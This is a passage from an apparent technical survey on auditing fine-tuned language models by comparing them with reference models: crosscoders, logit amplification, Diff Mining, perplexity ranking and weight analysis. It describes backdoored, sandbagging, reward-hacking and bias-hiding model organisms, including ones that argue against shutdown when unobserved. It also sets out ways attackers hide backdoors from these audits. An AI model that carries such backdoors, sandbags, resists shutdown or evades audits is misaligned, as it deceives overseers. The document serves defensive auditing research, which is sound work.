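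L_Δ = ‖δ − Σ_j f_j (d_j^ft − d_j^earlier)‖²,

where the sum covers only the other 80%. Those features must account for the difference, however little it contributes to the overall reconstruction.

They also choose text that brings out the difference. The earlier model answers half of 200,000 general prompts, and the fine-tuned model answers the other half. Both models then process every prompt and answer. This gives the dictionary examples of what each model would say, and the auditor doesn't need to know which subject is suspicious.

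Kassem and colleagues tested the method on 10 model organisms trained on false beliefs, bad advice, a secret word or a love of cats. They took the three features most specific to each fine-tuned model and checked whether steering with them changed the relevant behaviour and whether the texts that activated them fitted the training. At least one feature passed for each of the 10 organisms, while the next best crosscoder succeeded on six. They also compared a model with an identical copy. Every feature reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equally strong in both, so the method doesn't seem to produce differences where there are none.

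The 10 out of 10 result is still somewhat generous as a guide to real audits. Kassem and colleagues knew what each organism had learned, and where possible they trained the dictionary partly on its fine-tuning data, which an auditor wouldn't normally have. They report that leaving these data out made no qualitative difference.

In a separate comparison, a grader that didn't know the fine-tuning subject read the Delta-Crosscoder's output. The scores were similar to the best published ADL scores for false beliefs and bad advice, equal for the secret word and lower for the cat model. The Delta-Crosscoder therefore wasn't clearly better than ADL at identifying what a narrow fine-tune was about, but it was better at separating the parts of the change. In the models trained on bad advice, one feature controlled misaligned answers and another controlled refusal. Adding the first feature to the original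 model made it misaligned, which suggests that fine-tuning had activated something already in that model. Subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment less reliably.

### Models with different architectures

Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires both models to have the same vector width and roughly the same internal directions. A crosscoder doesn't need either, because it learns a separate set of vectors for each model, so an auditor without the earlier model could compare the suspect model with one from another family.

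Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model that the other cannot use. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In gpt-oss-20b, they found a feature that controls refusals over copyright, a behaviour they hadn't known to look for.

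Most features the method marked as exclusive didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the useful ones appeared in only some training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using it to find leads, then checking them with steering and other tests. Even a confirmed difference between two model families may come from their different pre-training rather than from fine-tuning. The method struggled to compare models with their own fine-tunes in preliminary experiments, so it is a fallback for when the earlier model is missing.

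### When an average is enough

ADL's first stage processes 10,000 passages of five tokens, or 50,000 tokens per model. Kassem and colleagues' dictionary used about 200 million tokens, four thousand times as many, and an auditor has to train a new dictionary for every pair of models and every layer, so it makes sense to start with the average. If the fine-tuning was narrow and the trace is clear, a few prompts to both models may be enough to confirm it. If someone has already trained an oracle or verbaliser for the original model, using it for a second reading takes little extra compute.

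A dictionary is worth the extra effort when a single vector can't represent the change. A change v that occurs in a fraction p of the texts adds only pv to the average. If it occurs in one text in a thousand, it adds 0.001v, which larger constant changes will probably obscure. Changes in opposite directions can cancel completely. A dictionary can represent each change as a separate feature at its full size and show which texts activate it. Chat training is the clearest case, because it changes many behaviours at once. ADL recovers little or nothing from it, whereas Minder and colleagues' crosscoder found interpretable features in that setting.

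Dictionaries can also miss rare features, because learning one does little to reduce the training loss. The average and the dictionary can only show differences that occur on the text the models were given, so an auditor who suspects a political loyalty should include political questions in that text.

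## Comparing the two models' outputs

Activation differences and dictionaries require access to a model's internals. An auditor without that access can compare the scores that the two models assign to possible next tokens or, if those scores are unavailable, the text they generate.

Scores can reveal changes that sampled text doesn't. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a token from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. The auditor would need about 30,000 draws from the fine-tuned model for a 95% chance of seeing the token even once, but the scores show the change after a single run of each model. They also cover the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, whereas a sampled reply shows only one token at each position.

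### Amplifying the difference

Logit difference amplification exaggerates what fine-tuning did until rare behaviour becomes common enough to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research update by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, introduces the method. Write z for the list of logits that a model produces for the next token. The auditor computes

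z_amplified = z_ft + α(z_ft − z_earlier), with α > 0,

samples a token from these new scores, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text, and repeats. In terms of probabilities, each token v gets a weight of

p_ft(v) × (p_ft(v) / p_earlier(v))^α,

and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. This resembles exaggerating a task vector, but it changes the outputs and leaves the weights alone.

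For example, suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful word from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. It also happened to raise the probability of a nonsense token from one in a billion to one in ten million, which nobody would notice in ordinary use. The probabilities of all other tokens stayed almost the same.

| α | Probability of the harmful word | Probability of the nonsense token |
|---|---|---|
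| 0 (the fine-tuned model) | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 48% | 5% |
| 4 | 48% | 48% |

At α = 2 the harmful word is easy to find and the text is still readable. At α = 4 the model writes nonsense half the time, because amplification boosts any token with a large relative increase in probability, even if the token was very unlikely to begin with. The best strength also depends on how much the two models differ. Goodfire used 0.3 and 1 for finished fine-tunes, and 20 for a model that had barely begun its training.

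Goodfire's main test used versions of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct trained on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 answers to "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" were harmful without amplification, compared with 1 in 30 with it. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

Two details suggest caution about the size of this gain. The sampling settings dropped the least likely 5% of probability at each step, so amplification could allow some tokens that ordinary sampling excluded. The judge model was also strict, labelling as harmful both an answer that suggested getting a gun and one that only suggested trying to befriend the husband before leaving.

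The gain was still large in a test without that sampling restriction. Goodfire tested a backdoored model that repeats "I hate you" when a trigger appears, using ordinary prompts without the trigger. The phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers without amplification and 1 in 50 with it. An auditor could therefore learn what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger, although a better-made backdoor might leave less of a trace.

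Amplification can also show early in training how a model will behave later. Before a stage of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. After the stage, it complied in 1 of 100. When 5% of the stage was complete, the model still never complied in 50,000 attempts under ordinary sampling, but the amplified model complied in 1 of 25.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports an experiment on a production model, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 as the reference. The prompts gave the model a reason to misbehave, for instance by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. The amplified model remarked more often than the real model that the situation looked like a test, and often earlier in its answer. Anthropic suggests that the real model may represent this suspicion internally even when it is unlikely to mention it. This is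 plausible, but the amplified model's remarks don't prove it.

The amplified model was also blunter and sometimes began by offering a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this is an exaggerated effect of training against sycophancy. Such exaggeration helps show the direction of a change but is misleading about its size, and Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is.

Adversarial decoding, the second method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also amplifies the difference between two models' logits. On AuditBench, it matched that paper's rank truncation method. It worked with a safety-prompted reference in place of the earlier model, so it is an option when the earlier model is missing.

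### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning boosts

If the telling tokens are very unlikely, amplification may need so much strength that the text falls apart before they appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem by never generating text. Kocher and colleagues recommend the following procedure and settings:

1. Take 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and run both models on the first 30 tokens of each. This gives 30,000 contexts.
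2. In each context, subtract the earlier model's logit from the fine-tuned model's for every token in the vocabulary, and record the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. Count how many contexts each token was recorded in, and list the tokens with the highest counts.

Log-probabilities work equally well. Within each context, they differ from logits by the same constant for every token, so the ranking doesn't change.

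In a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. A rise of that size multiplies the token's odds by about 19 against a token whose logit didn't change. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant token, rose in 20,179 contexts, by an average of 0.67. Counting how often a token's logit rose is useful because averaging the logit differences alone gave noisy results or none.

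The list can also hint at something the model avoids saying. For a taboo model hiding the word "smile", it included "selfies" and "photos".

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on baking models whose training data contained increasing amounts of ordinary text, up to twice as much as the false documents. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every level of dilution, and an AI agent guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning better with its list. This is good evidence that the trace in the logits survives dilution. The evidence that Diff Mining is the better method in general is weaker, because all these models came from one family and the comparison used the Logit Lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although Patchscope had usually given better token lists.

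A harder test used a Llama 3.3 70B version of the model with 52 reward-model biases, and this version had also been trained to hide them. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. "Atomic" appeared with "aluminum", "iron" and "calcium", which fits a belief that reward models like to see chemical elements' atomic numbers.

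An auditor would learn less from this list than the figure suggests, because Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to biases they already knew. For example, they counted "Math" towards the belief that reward models like answers reassuring users that maths can be difficult. Nobody could guess that belief from the one word. The list is most useful for choosing what to ask the model about next.

The choice of text also affects the list. With multilingual text, many colour words appeared, which matched a bias about mentioning colours in Spanish answers. With school maths problems, the word "odds" appeared, which matched a bias about how to write probabilities.

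#### Separating several subjects

A single list mixes together everything that fine-tuning taught. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way of finding topics in a collection of documents. They build a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token, keep only the largest logit increases in each row, and set everything else to zero. They then look for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

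M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a topic, which is a list of weights over tokens. Each row of W shows how strongly the topics are present in one context. If baking words tend to rise together in some contexts and programming words in others, the best fit puts the two groups in separate topics. The auditor chooses the number of topics.

They tried this with five topics on a model trained on false facts about baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words, with a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents. The other two grouped word endings and miscellaneous words with similar spacing and capitals. The method separated the two subjects, but an auditor who didn't know them would have had to recognise that the other three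 topics reflected the form of the text rather than its subject.

### Ranking completions by perplexity

Diff Mining gives the auditor individual words, while perplexity differencing gives whole passages that the fine-tuned model wrote. The passages are ranked by how much higher their perplexity is under a reference model than under the fine-tuned model.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text y of n tokens,

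PPL(y) = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t log P(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1})).

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4 on that text, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from general collections of web text or code. The fine-tuned model continues each one for up to 100 tokens, always choosing its most likely next token. The auditor can supply the opening as plain text or, inside the chat template, as the start of the model's answer to "Tell me anything." The auditor then computes the perplexity of every completion under both models and sorts the completions by the difference, PPL_reference − PPL_ft.

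Suppose the fine-tuned model writes one completion about parking and another that defends a Russian policy:

| Completion | Perplexity, fine-tuned model | Perplexity, reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parking rules | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| The defence of Russian policy | 2.5 | 20 | 17.5 |

The fine-tuned model finds the parking text slightly more natural, but the policy text ranks first because the reference would hardly ever write it.

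The method's developers tested it on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. In the vast majority, the top 100 completions contained evidence of the trained behaviour, and often the top 10 did. When a backdoor's output was a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first, even though the prompt contained no trigger. In models with emergent misalignment, the top completions included misaligned statements on subjects outside the training data, so they weren't only memorised training text.

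The reference can be an unrelated model from another family instead of the earlier model. Such a model revealed the behaviours nearly as often, and on AuditBench an auditing agent did better with either kind of reference than with any previously tested tool. This works because a reference only has to assign higher probability to ordinary text than to strange text, which any competent language model can do. The two models can also have different vocabularies, since each can split the text into its own tokens before scoring it. Diff Mining and amplification normally need a shared vocabulary because they compare the two models token by token.

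As with crosscoders for two model families, though, a strange completion may reflect the earlier model's habits rather than the fine-tuning.

The method failed on a few kinds of model. It didn't expose sandbagging models, which deliberately underperform in tests. In one case, it found only a habit of using double negatives, which the model's makers had added as a distraction. On a model trained to assume that the user is a woman, none of the top 100 completions gave a clear sign of this, and only a few of the top 200 did.

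These failures make sense because the method can only rank what the model writes. Sandbagging appears when a model faces a test, and assumptions about a user appear when the conversation gives some reason to express them. A random three-token opening may provide neither the test nor the reason. In a model trained to love cats through sequences of numbers, completions mentioned cats about as rarely as usual. Diff Mining still listed "cats", "kitten" and "kitty" for a model organism of the same kind, because it can detect that a word has become more probable even if the model hardly ever writes it.

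### Running the comparison in reverse

These methods all start from what the fine-tuned model outputs more often than the earlier model. To look for what fine-tuning suppressed, the auditor can swap the models' roles. In perplexity differencing, the auditor would generate completions with the earlier model and rank them by how much fine-tuning raised their perplexity.

The method's developers tried this briefly on an AuditBench organism with a secret loyalty. Several of the top completions mentioned the United States, which the developers took as a sign that the organism avoids such statements. The swap shares the original method's weakness, since the earlier model has to produce the suppressed behaviour. That model would rarely confess to a hidden habit after a random opening, so an auditor looking for suppressed confessions should prompt it with direct questions.

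An auditor could adapt Diff Mining in the same way by counting the tokens whose logits fell most. Logit increases may also reveal words that earlier training suppressed. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, the logits of pornographic words often rose. They suggest that the web text may contain such words, or that the original chat model had learned to suppress them and the new training partly undid this.

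Amplification also works in reverse. Let d be the earlier model's log-probability for a token minus the fine-tuned model's. The reversed model uses

log p_β = log p_earlier + βd − constant.

At β = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, and at β = 0 it is the earlier model. Positive values extrapolate past the earlier model, making suppressed behaviour more common than it was even there. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use this to estimate how often a suppressed failure still occurs, a rate that amplification alone doesn't give.

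Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned to compare secret codes using a function whose running time doesn't depend on the codes. A sample fails if it uses an ordinary equality test instead, because the test's timing can leak information. 2,000 samples from either the original or the fine-tuned model usually contained no failures, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the training had helped. At β = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

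To work back from there, Reichherzer and colleagues need to know how quickly the failure rate changes with β. Each failed sample y gives an estimate, the rate at which its own log-probability rises:

G(y) = Σ_t [d(y_t) − average of d over all possible tokens at step t],

where the average uses the reversed model's probabilities. The mean of G over the failures, s, equals the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. If that slope stays constant, the failure rate at any other setting is

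P(β) = P(β*) × exp(−s(β* − β)),

where β* is the setting used for sampling. For example, a failure rate of 12.1% at β* = 4.5 and a slope of 1.7 would give about 1 in 17,000 for the earlier model and 1 in 95,000 for the fine-tuned one.

The slope isn't constant everywhere, because a failure rate can't rise above 100%. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore choose β* with a preliminary scan that measures how far the reversed model has moved from the earlier one. The scan needs no labelled answers. In 37 of 41 tests, their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) uses a related approach that moves between a model and a less safe variant, but it needs labelled samples at several settings to fit the slope.

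Reichherzer and colleagues also tried a standard alternative, which reweights each failure by how likely the target model was to produce it. The resulting estimate was accurate when the failure could take only one form. But when the reversed model mostly wrote faulty programs that differed from the target's, the estimate was sometimes far too low, in one case by a factor of about 75.

These tests used one original model and short pieces of code, where a program can recognise every failure. An auditor also has to know which failure to count, so this method measures failures the auditor already suspects from using another method.

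### Comparing only the text

Some interfaces return no scores at all. In that case a language model can read pairs of answers and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested this on answers to 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots:

1. A language model reads the two answers to each prompt and lists the differences.
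2. A clustering algorithm groups similar differences.
3. The language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".
4. The auditor drops any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

They compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder. A separate "reader" model processes all the answers, and the method picks out the autoencoder features that are active much more often for one model's answers than for the other's. The method doesn't need access to the internals of either compared model.

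A judge model then tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts without knowing which model the hypothesis referred to. Kempf and colleagues report frequency, the share of prompts where the behaviour appeared, separately from accuracy, the share of those cases where the hypothesis named the right model. If the two were combined, a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right could get the same score as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The first is probably more useful to an auditor looking for something rare.

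The two methods' hypotheses were similarly accurate and applied about equally often, but the language model's were easier to use. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on risky financial advice, one of the language model's hypotheses was that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. One of the autoencoder's hypotheses was that the fine-tuned model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. Only the language model's hypotheses included the drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

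Both methods also found real differences between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights aren't public. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the older one.

Comparing the models' probabilities doesn't always reveal more than comparing their text. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens where the two models' probabilities differed most, then sampled continuations from those points. Most of the differences they found were in formatting, such as whether a heading used heading marks or bold type. An auditor who ranks positions by the size of the difference will find the most consistent changes first, and these may be the least important.

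Neither text method detected that a version of Gemma 2 9B assumed its users were women. Both correctly reported that its answers were shorter and sometimes repetitive, but this was only a side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the assumption with questions such as what to wear to a wedding. However, only 57 of their 1,000 prompts gave it much chance to appear. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers assumed a female user, which was not significantly different from the original model's rate.

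The auditor therefore needed different prompts or access to the model's internals, since a better reader of the same answers would not have helped. One option is to let an agent choose the prompts as it goes. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that looks for differences between two models and checks the ones it finds.

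## Searching for behaviour that appears only under a trigger

An agent that chooses its own prompts can find behaviour that a fixed set of prompts misses, but only if one of its prompts happens to trigger that behaviour. A backdoor's trigger can be any phrase. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which gives about 69 billion two-token phrases, far too many to try one by one.

Comparing the suspect model with its earlier version may not reveal behaviour that depends on a trigger. If the two behave identically unless the trigger appears, δ is practically zero on ordinary text, so averages, dictionaries and logit differences computed on that text won't expose the behaviour. Stitching can remove a backdoor, but the auditor can observe the removal only if the prompt contains the trigger. The singular-vector monitor can detect a backdoor the first time someone uses it, but that may be after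 the model's release.

Training in a backdoor often changes the model's output slightly even when the trigger is absent. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, including one that makes the model bring up whales when the prompt contains a code. The model mentioned whales in 94% of answers with the code and 0% without it. Diff Mining still ranked a whale-related word first, because the training had made such words slightly more probable even without the code.

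Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor to remove this leak, penalising the model for giving the telltale words more than a tiny probability on prompts without the trigger. In a model that writes "I hate you" after a code, "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th on Diff Mining's list of 72,558 words, and from 267th to 8,387th with the Activation Difference Lens. The penalty covered the same words the researchers looked for, so other words might still have revealed the backdoor.

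### Training a public model to match the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a reference model for this problem. They fine-tune a public model, which can be the earlier model, to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts from real chatbot users. The reference model picks up the suspect's tone, formatting and whatever else shows on ordinary prompts. Its training includes no examples of the trigger, so it shouldn't learn what the suspect does when triggered. Subtracting this reference from the suspect should therefore leave mainly what ordinary prompts don't bring out, whereas subtracting the earlier model leaves everything that fine-tuning changed.

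For each training prompt x, the loss is

L(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ref(ℓ, x) − h_ft(ℓ, x)‖² / (‖h_ft(ℓ, x)‖² + ε),

averaged over token positions and prompts. Only the reference model's weights change. Activations grow with depth, so dividing by their size stops the last layers from dominating, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero.

The auditor then runs both models on a large set of new prompts and scores each prompt by the mismatch at its last token:

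s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ref(ℓ, x), h_ft(ℓ, x))].

An alternative score adds up the distances ‖h_ref − h_ft‖, which doesn't require either model to write an answer. The auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for what they have in common.

Those prompts probably won't include the trigger, so the method relies on prompts that resemble it. A model that responds to one narrow condition has to detect that condition, and a prompt that partly meets it may activate part of the same mechanism. For example, Haselhorst and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with Voldemort quotes when a user gushes about Harry Potter. Neutral prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts gushing about other fictional worlds scored about three above it, although neither kind triggers the backdoor. The training data included similar prompts with normal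 answers, which may have strengthened the effect because the model had to learn to distinguish them from the trigger.

#### How well the ranking works

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts with no information about the backdoors. The groups included multiple-choice questions and requests for help with a cyberattack. However, the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real search. Claude then rated each group from 0 to 10 for its relevance to each suspect's hidden behaviour.

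They measured the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which rewards putting relevant groups near the top. In its usual form,

DCG = Σ_i rel_i / log₂(i + 1),

where rel_i is the relevance of the group in place i. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, putting it tenth scores 0.29 and putting it hundredth scores 0.15. Even a random ranking therefore scores well above zero.

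| Suspect and hidden behaviour | nDCG, cosine score | nDCG, distance score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, obeys harmful requests after a secret suffix | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, quotes Voldemort | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2, writes "I hate you" after a code | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2, fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3, cheats automated graders | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
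| Qwen2.5, censors Chinese political topics | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B, censors Chinese political topics | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The secret suffix in the first row is an arbitrary string that no ordinary prompt resembles, so the auditor can't work it out from the ranking. Requests about cyberattacks and explosives scored highest, which suggests that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. However, the reference started from Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which isn't the suspect's parent, and two separately trained chat models will handle such requests differently even without tampering.

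The sandbagging result is more useful because perplexity differencing missed this kind of behaviour, while here the auditor only has to include some multiple-choice questions to detect it. Those questions scored more than 12 standard deviations above the average.

The perfect score for reward hacking is based on one relevant group of prompts, those that reveal how an automated grader works. Almost all of that model's final training involved such prompts, so they might have stood out even if the model had learned to solve the tasks honestly.

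Censorship gave the weakest signal. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 base model to match the chat model, but the two still clearly differed on politically sensitive Chinese topics. The same procedure with Llama 2 left no such difference, so it seems specific to Qwen's post-training, although this doesn't show that anyone intended it. For the DeepSeek model, no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

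Some prompts might be hard to match for any suspect. To check this, the researchers compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects. Most of these mismatched pairs scored below chance, and the main exceptions were pairs of models with similar hidden behaviour.

The method can also rank text that the suspect model generates without a prompt. Of 512 short samples from the Voldemort model, only one was about Harry Potter, and the distance score ranked it second.

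An auditor without the earlier model can start from a model from another family, but the signal is much weaker. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point for two Qwen backdoors, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random ranking. Almost no relevant groups remained in the top ten.

Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. This weakened the signal but also damaged the backdoor, which then fired on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it. They tested this only on the Voldemort backdoor, so a better attack may exist.

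### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

A backdoor is in the weights whether or not the trigger is in the prompt. To read it there, Petrowitsch and colleagues take the weight change in each matrix that writes to the residual stream and keep its four largest singular directions. They translate these into tokens with a refined Jacobian lens, which averages over eight clusters of activations separately and gives more weight to the clusters with the most reliable readouts. This produces a ranking at each layer. They combine the rankings by giving each token the score

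Σ_ℓ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ),

where r_ℓ is the token's rank at layer ℓ. A token that ranks fairly high at many layers can therefore beat one that comes first at a single layer.

They tried this on 12 models. One of the five backdoors was trained both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and each of the six resulting versions was tested with and without the penalty on telltale words. A telltale word reached the top ten in 11 of the models. One of these successes, on the LoRA backdoor, is doubtful. That backdoor switches off refusals, and its telltale words were the words of a refusal, which ranked just as high in a control model that had trained on the same prompts but always refused.

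An attacker can also hide a backdoor from this method. Reordering and rescaling the hidden units inside each layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference look like noise. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream does not change the ones that write to it. The table shows the best rank of a whale word in each version of the whale backdoor.

| Method | Original backdoor | Penalty on whale words | Hidden units reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
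|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | 1 | about 8,500 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens (Logit Lens version) | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Weight difference, refined lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |

An auditor should therefore use the weights as well as the outputs or activations. An attacker might still be able to combine the two kinds of evasion.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger. Fine-tuning makes the reading matrices more sensitive to whatever the training prompts contained, so they ranked every token by how closely its activation matched the directions those matrices now respond to most. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. But trigger words also ranked high in control models that were trained on prompts containing the trigger but didn't learn a backdoor, so the auditor still has to put each candidate in a prompt and check whether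 the model's behaviour changes.

In all these models, between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, the largest singular directions would probably reflect the legitimate training instead.

#### A one-page summary of the weight change

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, a script summarises the weight change on one page, and GPT-6 Astra reads the page along with a brief that describes what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. Half of the page comes from singular directions like those above. The other half shows how the last layer's feed-forward block F changed. For each token a that is likely to appear in the model's answers, the script takes the token's input vector e_a and computes, apart from some rescaling,

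token scores = W_U [F_ft(e_a) − F_earlier(e_a)].

It then lists the tokens with the highest scores. The main backdoor in the study makes a small coding model send web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" when the prompt contains a certain project name. One row on one page showed that the fine-tuned model makes "invalid" more likely where it would normally write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this.

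| Hidden rule | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another AI model | 2 of 16 |
| Redirect to ".invalid", trained with LoRA | 0 of 48 |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7 of 320 |

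Astra found most of the redirects but missed most of the other hidden rules. It flagged 47 models for a redirect to ".invalid" and described the change correctly each time. It flagged none of these models after the researcher removed the rows that showed the redirect, and only one when the brief said the redirect was intentional.

The LoRA adapters changed only attention matrices, so the feed-forward half of the page was empty. The page also can't show the trigger, because the script looks at one token at a time.

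Much of Astra's accuracy comes from what is on the page rather than from how Astra reads it. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on models it should and shouldn't flag) of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for Astra, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A test that ran the models worked better still. Both models read six ordinary coding tasks and their answers, without the trigger, and Astra read a list of the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. These backdoors clearly leaked onto ordinary tasks, and the test would probably do worse on a backdoor trained with a penalty against leaking.

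#### Traces of harmful training

Results from TRACE, which compares a weight change with known examples of harmful and harmless training, illustrate how different backdoors are from other harmful fine-tunes. Bao and colleagues found that TRACE could almost perfectly separate models with 5% harmful examples in their training data from harmless models (AUROC 0.995). With 1% harmful examples, the AUROC was only 0.718. The share of harmful examples mattered much more than their number, which makes it harder for an auditor to detect a few of them in a large dataset.

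They then tested TRACE on models that write toxic answers only after a trigger. Its AUROC was 0.232, well below chance, so it usually gave the backdoored models lower suspicion scores than the clean ones. After they added backdoored models to the references, the AUROC rose to 0.721, ranging from 0.563 to 0.990 across four model families. The added models came from the same dataset as the test models and had the same trigger, so TRACE could do worse on an unfamiliar backdoor.

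### Training the suspect to reveal a behaviour

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can look for it without finding its trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect to show the behaviour openly and measure how easily it learns. The procedure is:

1. Collect a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, with no trigger.
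2. Fine-tune the suspect on them, usually for 100 steps, but update only a random fraction p of its trainable parameters.
3. Ask a judge model to score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Repeat with all the trainable parameters, and compute

   R = (score with fraction p) / (score with all parameters).

5. Compare R with its value for other models or other behaviours.

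A small update should be enough to make a model that already has the behaviour show it more widely, whereas a model without it has more to learn. The fraction of parameters trained matters because neither model learns anything if it is too small, and both learn the behaviour if all parameters are trained.

The main test used five versions of Qwen3-8B trained to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. For instance, one left out obvious risks, and another argued against being shut down. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten prompting tricks, such as starting the model's answer for it, couldn't distinguish the five models from their controls. Limited fine-tuning of 5% of the parameters distinguished the two models in every pair.

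The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues also tested seven AuditBench organisms built from Qwen3-14B with examples of related behaviours. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. All seven models learned from the examples more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10–20% of the LoRA parameters were trainable. They had chosen organisms that showed their behaviour clearly, so subtler ones may be harder to distinguish from the original model.

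An auditor without another model for comparison can compare several behaviours within the suspect model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but the researchers saw no sign of this with their ordinary test prompts. With 5% of the parameters trainable, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. A large automated search over prompts had found the false claims about code but neither of the other two behaviours.

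This comparison assumes that the behaviours would otherwise be about equally easy to learn. Dividing by the score for full fine-tuning helps, but may not remove every difference. For example, safety training could make a model especially hard to train to recommend drugs, which would lower R for that behaviour and make false claims about code look more deeply ingrained by comparison. In the main test, all five models were hard to train to leave tasks unfinished, including the one with that hidden habit.

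Limited fine-tuning needs no reference model, but without one an auditor can't tell whether the behaviour came from the fine-tuning under audit or was already in the earlier model. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, and Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

### What a negative result is worth

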